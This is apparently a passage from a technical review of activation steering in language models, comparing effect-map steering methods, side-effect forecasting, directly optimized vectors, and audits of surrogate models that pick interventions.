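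Sparse autoencoder features performed poorly on AxBench, partly because of how its researchers chose them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and these nearly matched AxBench's results for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. A set of candidate directions can therefore contain useful ones that a poor selection method misses.

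Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods in 2026, using the same three ratings and choosing each method's strength to maximize its overall score. The next table shows changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, on prompts in English and in four other languages. A-PSR learns a direction for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. RePS learns a single direction by training on preferences between responses.

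| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

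Probe weights did worse than all of these, raising the overall score by less than 0.1 in English. RePS also steers along a single direction, but it increased concept expression about three times as much as the mean difference did, with a smaller loss of fluency and a larger loss of relevance. The mean difference was applied at its own best strength, so its small gain is more likely due to the direction than to the strength.

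Changing the language had little effect on how strongly any of these five methods expressed the concept, but it more than doubled the losses of relevance and fluency with the mean difference. A test that checks only for the target concept would miss these losses.

Yang and colleagues suggest that learned methods do better because training gives them feedback on the task, whereas a mean difference is computed from activation statistics, without information about the vector's effects. But the mean difference needs little data. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more.

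## Steering vectors computed from a fitted effect map, 2024 onward

In 2024, Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear map from steering vectors to their measured effects, which provides information that probe weights and mean differences don't. They tried two ways of using the map to find a vector for a chosen effect, and one scored three times as high as the other.

### Sparse autoencoder features

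Fitting an effect map requires a way to describe a change in text as a list of numbers. Chalnev and colleagues used the features of a sparse autoencoder. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the hidden state has 2,304 entries. Individual entries rarely have a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than the hidden state has entries.

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state into a longer list of feature activations, 16,384 in this case. The decoder has a fixed vector for each feature. It multiplies each vector by the feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a constant. Developers train the encoder and decoder together so that this sum is close to the original hidden state and nearly all the activations are zero for any one token.

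Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. Feature 4230 of this autoencoder, for example, is active on text about weddings and marriage. Some concepts have no feature of their own. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, Chalnev and colleagues found no feature that was active only on text about London, so they combined three features, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

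The obvious way to steer towards a feature is to add its decoder vector to the hidden state, but the effect can differ from what the feature's label suggests, as with the feature for months. In another case, adding the decoder vector of a feature that is active on the word "say" increased the activity of a feature for "hello".

### Measuring effects and fitting the map

To measure the effect of a steering vector, Chalnev and colleagues had the steered model write many short continuations, ran the text back through the model, and averaged the activation of each feature. They then subtracted the averages for text from the unsteered model. The result, y, lists the change in average activation for each of the 16,384 features.

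They did this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger autoencoder trained at the same layer. They chose a separate strength for each vector because some directions disturb the model much more than others. At the chosen strength, the model's loss on text rose by 0.5, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.6.

They then rescaled every vector to length 1 and fitted

ŷ = xM + b

by minimizing the mean squared error. Here x is the vector, M is a matrix with 2,304 rows and 16,384 columns, and b is a list of constants. Column j of M, written M_j, holds the estimated influence of each entry of x on feature j. The constants in b are roughly the changes that steering causes whatever the vector.

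The vectors probably don't cover all directions equally, even though there are about 22 of them for each of the 2,304 coefficients in a column. The estimate of M is least certain in the directions they cover least.

### Inverting the map and maximizing it

With 2,304 entries to choose and 16,384 effects to match, the pseudoinverse usually can't match them all, so it minimizes the total squared miss. For a target of 1 on feature j and 0 on every other feature, and leaving b aside, the solution is

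(MMᵀ)⁻¹M_j

Chalnev and colleagues preferred a simpler formula, which they called SAE-targeted steering:

M_j/|M_j| − Mb/|Mb|

The result is then rescaled to length 1. The first term is the target column, M_j. Among all vectors of length 1, the one pointing in the same direction as M_j has the largest predicted effect on feature j, because its dot product with M_j is largest. The second term steers away from the shared changes in b, so the full formula maximizes the predicted effect on the target minus a penalty for those changes. Both methods therefore optimize the same surrogate, one by inverting it and the other by maximizing over vectors of limited length.

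The tests had nine goals, such as writing about weddings or sounding angry. For each goal and steering strength, the model wrote 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 1 to 10 for how well it met the goal and for coherence. Chalnev and colleagues rescaled the two average ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. Unsteered text scored only 0.64 for coherence, so a product above 0.5 is high.

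The next table gives each method's score at its best strength. The rotation method turns a feature's decoder vector into a steering vector without changing its length, then applies the same correction for b.

| Goal | Mean difference | Decoder vector | Target column minus bias term | Pseudoinverse | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.246 |
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.003 | 0.087 |
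| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.064 | 0.407 |
| French | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.191 | 0.372 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 | 0.072 | 0.275 |
| Love | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.268 | 0.385 |
| Praise | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.064 | 0.283 |
| Wanting to die | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.217 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.531 |
| Average | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.120 | 0.312 |

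On average, the pseudoinverse did slightly worse than the plain decoder vector, which needs no effect map. The shortfall varied widely. The pseudoinverse kept 90% of the target column's score for wanting to die and 78% for anger, but only 10% for weddings and less than 1% for Christian text.

The pseudoinverse vector must have pointed in a worse direction, because every method was tested at its best steering strength. Inverting a small singular value can also make a vector far too long, but length alone can't explain the result.

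Chalnev and colleagues ran this comparison on one model, at one layer, with one fitted map. They repeated the other main tests on Gemma-2-9B. The target column averaged 0.338 there and the mean difference averaged 0.253, although the mean difference did better on four of the nine goals. They didn't report a pseudoinverse result for that model.

### Amplified estimation error

The inverse in (MMᵀ)⁻¹M_j gives extra weight to the directions that the map estimates to be weakest. Suppose two mixes of activations have singular values of 1 and 0.1, and the target feature draws equally on both. The target column is then proportional to (1, 0.1), and the pseudoinverse vector to (1, 10). When both are rescaled to length 1, the pseudoinverse vector consists almost entirely of the weak mix, and its predicted effect on the target is about a fifth of the target column's.

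Suppose the weak mix has no influence on the target, and its estimated strength is all noise. The target column then loses 1% of its effect, while the pseudoinverse vector loses half. A user can compensate by strengthening the vector, but a vector ten times as strong may ruin the text before the topic appears.

Maximization can choose a good steering direction even when the estimated effect map is very noisy. If the error in a column is as long as the true column and at right angles to it, steering along the estimated column still produces 71% of the largest possible effect. The predicted effect is twice the actual effect, so the optimizer's curse still applies.

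The rotation result fits this explanation. The target column gives more weight to directions with strong estimated effects, the pseudoinverse gives more weight to those with weak ones, and a rotation doesn't stretch any direction. Rotation averaged 0.312, much closer to the target column than to the pseudoinverse. However, rotation starts from decoder vectors and uses the map differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

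### Targets that forbid related features

Even a perfect map could give a poor vector if the target describes text nobody would want. A target list with 1 for weddings and 0 everywhere else describes text about weddings that doesn't mention marriage, families or invitations any more than usual.

The measured effects of the wedding feature's own decoder vector show how unnatural it is to raise that feature alone. The vector raised the wedding feature by 2.35, a feature for wedding invitations and venues by 2.42, one for marriage by 0.74 and one for visiting family by 0.71. Against a target of 2.35 for the wedding feature and 0 for everything else, the squared error is about 5.5 with no steering and about 9.8 with this vector, counting only its ten largest effects. By the pseudoinverse's criterion, leaving the model unsteered is therefore better than producing this natural mix of wedding features.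 To do better, the pseudoinverse has to find a vector that raises the wedding feature while suppressing the features that usually accompany it.

Maximizing the effect on one feature does not limit the effect on others, so related features can rise too. This may explain why the gap is so large for weddings. It is harder to say why anger would have fewer related features than Christianity, and nobody has measured whether the gap across the nine goals grows with the number of related features.

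### Side effects in the scaling of the data

Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the choice of training strengths prevents the target column from having severe side effects, even though it ignores every other feature. Suppose vectors A and B each raise the target feature by 0.05 per unit of strength, but A reaches the permitted loss at a strength of 20 and B only at 80. The recorded effects are 1 for A and 4 for B. After both vectors are rescaled to length 1, the fitted map favours B because it raises the target feature more for the same loss.

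This helps explain why the target column works. It doesn't by itself explain why the pseudoinverse fails, since both use the same M. But if M already accounts for damage, requiring zero change in 16,383 other features adds little protection and may introduce problems with noise and forbidden features.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that features differ in how much strength they need. The paper looked for the smallest strength at which a feature would make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Among the features that reached this threshold at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the strength needed ranged from 2 to 10. Features whose decoder vectors lay close to many others tended to need less, with a rank correlation of −0.29 on that model and −0.55 on Gemma-2-9B at the same layer.

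Khan and colleagues think that steering a crowded feature also activates neighbours that promote the same behaviour. If so, an inversion that cancels the neighbours would remove their contribution to that behaviour. But Khan and colleagues measured the strength needed to change refusals, whereas Chalnev and colleagues measured the strength that damages predictions. A feature could change refusals at low strength and damage predictions only at high strength.

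### An inversion that worked

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, got good results from a very similar formula. They looked for the change δ to a hidden state that shifts a concept by a set amount while disturbing the model's next-token predictions as little as possible. For small changes, the disturbance is ½δᵀGδ, where G comes from the derivatives of the later layers and the output probabilities. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the best change is proportional to

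G⁻¹q

The pseudoinverse of an effect map M solves the same kind of problem, giving the direction that achieves a chosen effect on the target with the smallest total squared change across all features. But M comes from noisy measurements averaged over many texts, while G comes from the model's own computation on the current text. Wang and colleagues also added a small constant to the diagonal of G, as in ridge regularization, and recalculated the direction after each step.

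They compared this with steering along q itself, at strengths that changed the concept equally. In the median case, steering along q, without the inverse, caused 1.3 times as much unwanted change on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much on Llama 3 8B and 2.5 times as much on Qwen3 8B. The figures for the two larger models are for early and middle layers.

So inversion can beat the direct route when the matrix is accurate, which makes estimation error a more likely cause of the earlier failure. The evidence is indirect, though, because the concepts were three verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and the tests covered next-token predictions rather than whole texts. Changing a verb's ending probably requires few other changes, so these experiments provide little evidence about a target that excludes related features.

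### Separating the explanations

A ridge sweep would be a good first experiment. It replaces the pseudoinverse with

(MMᵀ + λI)⁻¹M_j

When λ is 0, this is the pseudoinverse vector. As λ grows, its direction approaches that of the target column, so varying λ moves between the two methods. If a small λ closes most of the gap in score between them, the cause is probably noise in the weakest directions. If the score keeps rising until the vector is almost the target column, either the target is wrong or protection against side effects is unnecessary with this map.

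A fair sweep would also apply the same correction for b at every λ. The original comparison may not have done this; the paper doesn't say how the pseudoinverse version handled b. If it solved xM + b = t with a target of 1 on a single feature, much of x may have served only to cancel b, whose nine largest entries have a combined length of 1.7.

Ridge both reduces noise and relaxes the requirement of zero side effects, so the sweep alone can't distinguish between the explanations. The next table lists the result each explanation predicts for three other experiments.

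| Experiment | Amplified error | Forbidden related features | Side effects in the scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the map to each half of the data and invert both | The two vectors differ greatly | The two vectors agree | The two vectors agree |
| Measure the features that the inverted vector changes | They differ from the prediction | They match the prediction, but the text is still poor | No clear expectation |
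| Refit the map with every training vector at the same strength | Inversion still fails | Inversion still fails | The target column has more side effects |

Comparing the two halves takes almost no extra work because it uses existing data. The second experiment needs only one new round of generated text for each goal. Chalnev and colleagues rated the text that the competing vectors produced but didn't report the feature changes, so readers can't tell whether the map mispredicted the inverted vectors' effects or predicted them accurately but the target itself was bad.

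One could also replace the list of zeros with the average feature changes in ordinary text about weddings. If inversion then worked, the earlier failure would be largely due to the original target. More than one explanation may hold, and their relative importance could differ between weddings and anger.

### A doubt about the judge

The target column's score may be slightly too high. At moderate strengths, steering with the column produced text that GPT-4o mini rated as more coherent than unsteered text. Chalnev and colleagues traced this to the bias term. Steering with that term alone raised the coherence score from about 0.64 to 0.72, while random vectors left it flat and then lowered it.

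The term may suppress features of broken text. But it also made the model write more names, and at a strength of 100 almost every continuation had one. In one sample, the model described the film *Still Alice* as based on the memoir of "Alice Koda", when it is based on a novel by Lisa Genova. The judge may give higher marks to text containing names, whether or not the text makes sense. The term could also have helped with the London goal, which was to produce a name.

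Even if the whole rise were judge error, it would inflate the coherence score by only about an eighth. Reducing the target column's average by that much gives 0.32, still far above the pseudoinverse's 0.120. The larger unknown is how much the bias term contributes on each goal, because the published scores don't include the target column without it.

### Targets with several features

A target can include related features instead of forbidding them. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such targets from short lists of example sentences. To steer toward love, they used wanted examples such as "You are the light of my life" and unwanted ones such as "I don't care". They subtracted the average feature activations on the unwanted examples from those on the wanted ones, dropped features that are active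 on more than 1% of tokens or mainly at the start of a text, and kept up to eight of the remaining features with the largest increases.

They put this list through the effect map that Chalnev and colleagues had released. They added up the map's columns for the chosen features, weighted by the features' values, and subtracted the bias term, without inverting the map.

| Model | Mean difference | One target feature | Several target features |
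|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.365 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.347 | 0.398 |

The score for a single feature on the smaller model closely matches the original 0.360. Using several features raised that model's scores on eight of the nine goals, with the largest gain on praise, from 0.268 to 0.591. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Soo and colleagues chose the number of features separately for each goal. They also used the same judge and bias term, so the doubt about names applies here too.

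They also tried targets that included decreases in some features. This often made the text worse, and they suggest that suppressing a wide range of features removes patterns the model needs for coherent writing. The pseudoinverse is meant to keep other features from rising, though not to lower them, so this result somewhat supports the idea that its target was at fault.

All these scores came with damage to the model's other abilities that the judge's ratings mostly don't reflect. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity began to rise noticeably at a strength of about 40, and scores on a broad knowledge test fell sharply between 50 and 150. The strengths that gave the best short texts, 80 for love and 100 for the original London vector, were therefore high enough to cause this damage.

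### Predicting side effects before steering

Someone who already has a steering vector can also use an effect map to predict its side effects and decide what to check, without using the map to design anything.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added each feature's decoder vector at the last token of many passages, then measured whether the effect on the next-token scores pointed the same way in every passage and how many features in a later layer changed. The predictors were properties computable without steering, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is.

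The correlation between predicted and measured ranks for the number of later features that changed was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B. Duan also used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new passages. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean changed 26% fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy, but in Gemma they changed only 4% fewer. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not transfer to another.

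In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that people would notice, such as thoroughness, refusal and admitting uncertainty. They steered three models with mean-difference vectors and had another model rate every response on 67 behaviours. Each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides the intended one. Random vectors barely changed any ratings, so these effects depend on the vector's direction.

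In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this difference in sign.

Ong and colleagues forecast the effects of steering vectors using only unsteered text. They fit one linear map that predicts a later hidden state from an earlier one, and a probe for each behaviour at the later layer. Passing a steering vector through the map and then through a behaviour's probe gives the predicted effect on that behaviour. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

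| Way of predicting a new vector's effects | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Map and probes from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement on other prompts | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The figures are average rank correlations with the measured effects. The forecast is useful for choosing which behaviours to test first, and it needs at most about 2,000 ordinary responses per model, while measuring every effect took about 128,000 steered ones. But it is far less reliable than steering the model and measuring the effects. If someone has already measured the effects of a similar vector, copying those is also more accurate than the forecast.

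These results also suggest that inverting a map between behaviours would be risky. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the measured effects, and the 67 behaviours had fewer than five effective dimensions. Changing one behaviour while keeping the other 66 fixed would mean relying on the small remaining differences, where errors matter most.

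*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to predict whether a vector will work. Steering is likely to work if the vector's direction gives the target word a high score when read this way. Across five models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how steerable a concept was. The method suits concepts with an obvious target word better than broad traits such as thoroughness.

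In their October 2026 comparison of 23 steering methods, Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Some side effects therefore have a consistent direction, which a map could learn. None of the 23 methods computes its vector from an effect map, so it is unknown how the target column would do on the comparison's tests of mathematics, refusals and bias.

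### Vectors optimized directly on the model

A researcher can skip the fitted map and adjust the steering vector by gradient descent through the language model itself. This avoids the map's error, but the training objective can still differ from the researcher's goal.

One method in the comparison by Yang and colleagues trains a vector to make example responses more probable. On Gemma-2-2B, it increased concept expression more than twice as much as the mean difference did, but also lowered relevance about twice as much.

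Part of the damage may come from steering at every token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the direction and strength together and add the vector only to a few tokens of the prompt. On the AxBench concepts, this did better than adding a vector throughout the answer and preserved more of the model's general ability.

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, evaluate the steered model's actual replies in every round of training. They wanted a tutoring model to use a chosen teaching move, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. In each round, the model writes replies with the current vectors, and a judge model labels the move in each reply and rejects irrelevant or badly written ones. Training then updates the vectors to make replies with the wanted move more probable than the others, and the next round starts from the updated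 vectors. Each round therefore collects data from the region the search has reached, as retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons does.

The vectors controlled the tutor's moves while keeping replies relevant and fluent, including on student conversations not used in training. The same judge model scored both training and test replies, so a study with 30 teachers is more independent evidence. In that study, 22 teachers preferred the steered conversation to an unsteered one. The teachers had first adjusted the controls and regenerated the steered conversation until they were satisfied, which gave it an advantage.

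Direct optimization had much less success with correct reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to play an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. Probes could predict from its activations whether it would succeed, and by the end of an attempt they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

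Nwadike and colleagues then optimized vectors to make correct final answers more probable. In the best result they show, steering attention heads with these vectors on 256 new problems corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones. Steering with mean differences corrected five and spoiled four, while steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Changing the layer, the strength or the point of intervention did not consistently improve the results. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

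Steering may have failed to improve accuracy for two reasons, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more. The optimization raised the probability of a known answer, but in the test the model had to write out its own search, where small early changes could alter the steps that followed. A single vector also adds the same change to every problem, while the right next step depends on the numbers in the problem. The result may not hold for larger models, where other researchers have improved accuracy by steering behaviors such as how often the model stops to reflect.

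## Testing a surrogate at the designs it selects

Someone who plans to use a surrogate for hundreds of choices often can't measure the result of every one, so they need to know how often those choices will turn out badly. They can't learn this from the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary cases. Ma and Zhao proved that a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² can still select the worst possible intervention. They propose an audit in which the auditor runs the search many times, carries out the intervention it selects each time, and counts the failures.

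### What an accuracy score leaves out

A surrogate can explain nearly all the variation in the true values, giving an R² close to 1, and still overrate one bad candidate so much that it gets the highest score and is selected. This happened in the earlier example with 10,000 candidates. Adding more candidates that the surrogate scores correctly brings R² even closer to 1 without changing which candidate is selected.

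Average error is no better as a guide. Suppose one of 100 candidates is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and two surrogates both have a mean squared error of 0.04. Surrogate A is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate, so it scores the good one at 0.8 or more and the others at 0.2 or less, and picking the highest score selects the good one. Surrogate B is exactly right about 99 candidates but scores one worthless candidate at 2, so picking the highest score selects that one.

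With language models, an overall correlation can also combine agreement across prompts with agreement among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with reference ratings at 0.47, but choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

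About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Knowing that some prompts get worse answers doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons were ties. Easy comparisons can hide this problem, since adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

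### Predictions as proposals, not measurements

Ma and Zhao separate two uses of information in a search. Any information can help decide what to try next, including the surrogate's predictions and further models trained on them. But only true evaluations should be used to decide which candidate is best, when to stop, or what value to report.

Under this rule, the chance of a wrong conclusion, such as accepting a poor candidate, provably stays below a level chosen in advance, however bad the surrogate is. A bad surrogate only wastes evaluations. The proof requires confidence intervals that remain valid while the search determines what to measure.

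Without the rule, a search can make the surrogate's errors look like confirmed results. Suppose candidates A and B have true values of 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. A program repeatedly records these predictions as if they were measurements, without testing either candidate. The averages stay at 1 and 0, while the confidence intervals shrink as records accumulate. Once each interval extends less than 0.5 on either side of its average, the intervals no longer overlap, and the program selects A as the better candidate.

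Ma and Zhao searched for good settings for a machine-learning method. When a sound surrogate proposed candidates and only measured ones could be recommended, the search reached a target quality in 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random proposals. A surrogate trained only on poor settings slowed the search for most of its 340 evaluations, but the recommendations were still based on measured results. When they relied on that surrogate's predictions without measuring anything, it predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, and the true score was 0.34.

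The rule still allows statistical methods that use true evaluations to correct the predictions. It excludes treating an uncorrected prediction as a result.

### Why random checks mislead

Measuring random candidates can understate how often a surrogate badly overpredicts the candidates a search selects. Suppose the surrogate badly overpredicts 1% of random candidates. The chance that a pool of 100 independent candidates contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Overprediction raises a candidate's score, so the search is more likely to select it. If the overpredicted candidates always score highest, the search will select one of them about 63% of the time.

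To guarantee a failure rate below 5% in this way, the tester would have to show that the surrogate badly overpredicts fewer than about 1 in 2,000 candidates. That takes measuring about 5,800 randomly chosen candidates and finding no bad overpredictions.

Testing on random candidates can also make a safe surrogate look dangerous. Some of Ma and Zhao's random forests and nearest-neighbour models badly overpredicted around a third of random candidates, but almost never selected one of them from a large pool. Two ridge regressions fitted by the same recipe had failure rates of 24.7% and 25.2% on random candidates. When they selected from pools of 1,000, one had a failure rate of 0% and the other 100%.

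### Auditing the winners

Measuring the candidates the surrogate selects avoids this problem. In each round, the auditor draws a new pool of the size the search will use and measures only the candidate with the highest prediction. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 60 rounds without a failure would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty rounds without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. An auditor who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 93 rounds.

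The number of rounds depends on what the auditor wants to show, but not on the size of the pool, because each measured winner has already gone through the selection. The table lists what three claims require for pools of 100, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Measured in each round | True evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of winners are much worse than predicted | The winner | About 60 |
| At most 20% of winners fall below a stated value | The winner | 120 |
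| At most 10% of winners are much worse than the best in their pool | The winner and one new random candidate | 5,990 |

For the second claim, the auditor sorts the 120 measured values and takes the twelfth lowest as the floor. This works for any surrogate, but a poor one will have a low floor. If the measurements are noisy, the auditor can lower the floor by about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. The limit is then 25% instead of 20%. Averaging four measurements of each winner halves the reduction in the floor.

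Auditing the third claim takes far more measurements because the auditor can't identify the best candidate in a pool without measuring the whole pool. Instead, each round compares the pool's winner with one new random candidate. If the new candidate is much better with probability q, the chance that a pool of N contains something much better than its winner is at most Nq. To keep this bound below 10% for pools of 100, q must be below 0.1%. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can give this guarantee with a number of measurements of substantially lower order.

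This certificate is also conservative. It counts a loss whenever a new candidate beats the winner, even if the surrogate would have ranked that candidate first. A perfect surrogate, which always picks the best of its pool, will therefore still lose some rounds. On an artificial problem with several nearly equal peaks, the certified failure rate could not fall below about 73% even for a perfect surrogate, whose real failure rate is zero. So failing this audit is not evidence that a surrogate is bad.

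### Results on three searches

Ma and Zhao tested the audits on three searches for which they had the true value of every candidate. The first covered 1,152 settings for standard machine-learning methods, the second covered 576 such settings, and the third covered 15,625 neural network designs from a public benchmark. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half of them on representative data and the rest on data from the worse half of the candidates.

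For each surrogate, they measured the value lost by taking its top-ranked candidate from a pool of 100 instead of the true best. They then checked how well two diagnostics tracked that loss: R² and the rate at which a new candidate beat the top-ranked one. The table gives the strength of each rank correlation.

| Search | Training data | Audit, thousands of rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
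| Gradient boosting settings | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting settings | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine settings | Representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support vector machine settings | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural network designs | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural network designs | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

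The third column overstates how well the audit predicts, because an audit with thousands of rounds nearly repeats the measurement it is meant to predict. The 120-round figures are a fairer test, and they are still higher than those for R² in every row. R² was a reasonable guide for the first search but a poor one for the network designs, and its value alone does not show which case applies.

The audit also made it possible to screen designs with few evaluations. Finding a network design in the top 1% by random drawing takes 100 evaluations on average. The design the surrogate ranked highest in a pool of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so measuring these top-ranked designs until one qualified took about four evaluations, a 25-fold reduction.

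That figure leaves out 200 evaluations to train the surrogate and 120 to audit it. Including them reduces the saving to 14-fold for 100 designs and 6-fold for 25. For fewer than about four designs, random drawing takes fewer evaluations. A search that learns from its own measurements would also be a stronger baseline than random drawing. If the goal is to prove which item on a fixed list is best, and nothing is known about how the items are related, every item needs at least one evaluation, so a surrogate saves none.

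### When an audit lapses

An audit applies only to the fitted surrogate, source of candidates and pool size it tested. A refitted surrogate needs a new audit, even if the fitting procedure is the same, as the two ridge regressions show.

Changing the candidates also ends the guarantee, though the damage can be gradual. When Ma and Zhao mixed extra weak network designs into the pools and kept the old floors, the floors held until about a fifth of the distribution had changed. When 39% had changed, up to 27% of winners fell below a floor for which the guarantee allowed at most 20%. A new 120-round audit restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. The guarantee also held after new audits in all 24 cases where Ma and Zhao changed the objective to accuracy on a different set of images. People rarely know how far their candidates have shifted, so they should repeat the audit after any change.

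This makes it awkward to audit a surrogate that is refit after every batch. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026) tested two such surrogates, ridge regression and a Gaussian process, using each to choose protein variants in batches of eight. After 64 measurements, the best variant found had an average fitness of 4.86 with ridge regression and 5.00 with the Gaussian process. Perfect selection, which always measures the eight best available variants, would have given 6.48. Ridge regression closed 35% of the gap between random and perfect selection, and the Gaussian process closed 41%.

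A 60-round audit would have used nearly the whole budget of that project. With so few measurements, it is better to choose only from measured variants and skip the audit. An audit is worthwhile once refitting stops and people want to use the surrogate's choices without measuring each one.

Larger batches can bring larger gains, but the cause of those gains can be hard to identify. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), researchers designed short strands of genetic material to bind the protein thrombin. The share of new designs that worked rose from 0% to 26% and then 42% over three rounds. But the first designs failed because of a fault in how they folded together with their attached primers, and the researchers changed the design software after that round.

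Ma and Zhao's results suggest measuring random candidates at first, then the surrogate's highest-ranked candidates once it is mostly accurate. On an artificial problem with false peaks, training on the candidates that the current surrogate ranked highest took 1,800 measurements to reach the third kind of certificate, while training on random candidates took 600. The highest-ranked candidates kept coming from the false peaks, so measuring them provided little information about the rest of the problem. When a surrogate was accurate except for scattered overestimates, correcting its predictions from the highest down restored the certificate after 50 to 530 measurements. Correcting random predictions had not restored it after 6,400.

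### Steering vectors, weight edits and reward models

Ma and Zhao did not test their audits on changes to language models, so what follows is an untested application. The audit is for a procedure that will produce many steering vectors or edits, because a researcher with only one can measure it directly. The calculation for 60 clean rounds requires only that the rounds are independent and resemble later uses, so a round can be a complete run of any search.

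| | Steering vectors | Weight edits | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts with | A random goal from the intended range | A random fact from the intended range | A new prompt |
| Candidate pool | Vectors from an effect map, with several ridge penalties and strengths | Edits at several layers, with several preservation weights | N responses from the policy |
| Limit on the search | Strength at which loss on ordinary text rises by a set amount | Largest weight change seen in sound edits | N, or the KL divergence |
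| True evaluation | Whole texts, rated for the goal, relevance and fluency, plus tests of other abilities | Whole answers, perplexity and unrelated facts | People's blind comparisons of the winner with a random response |
| Held-out prompts | New topics, tasks and languages | New paraphrases, yes-or-no questions, code and unsafe requests | Prompts absent from the reward model's training data |
| Stopping rule | Stop raising the strength when damage reaches a set limit | Stop adding edits when perplexity clearly rises or earlier edits fail | Stop raising N when people no longer prefer the new winners |

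For steering vectors, the effect map should rank candidates by the predicted effect on the goal minus the predicted side effects. A round fails if the measured effect is, say, less than half the predicted effect, or if relevance or fluency drops too far. Generated text varies, so testing each winner requires generating several texts.

A linear effect map may also make a bad fit easy to detect. Among Ma and Zhao's ridge regressions, a top prediction far above anything in the training data was an almost perfect sign of a bad fit, but this sign was useless for boosted trees.

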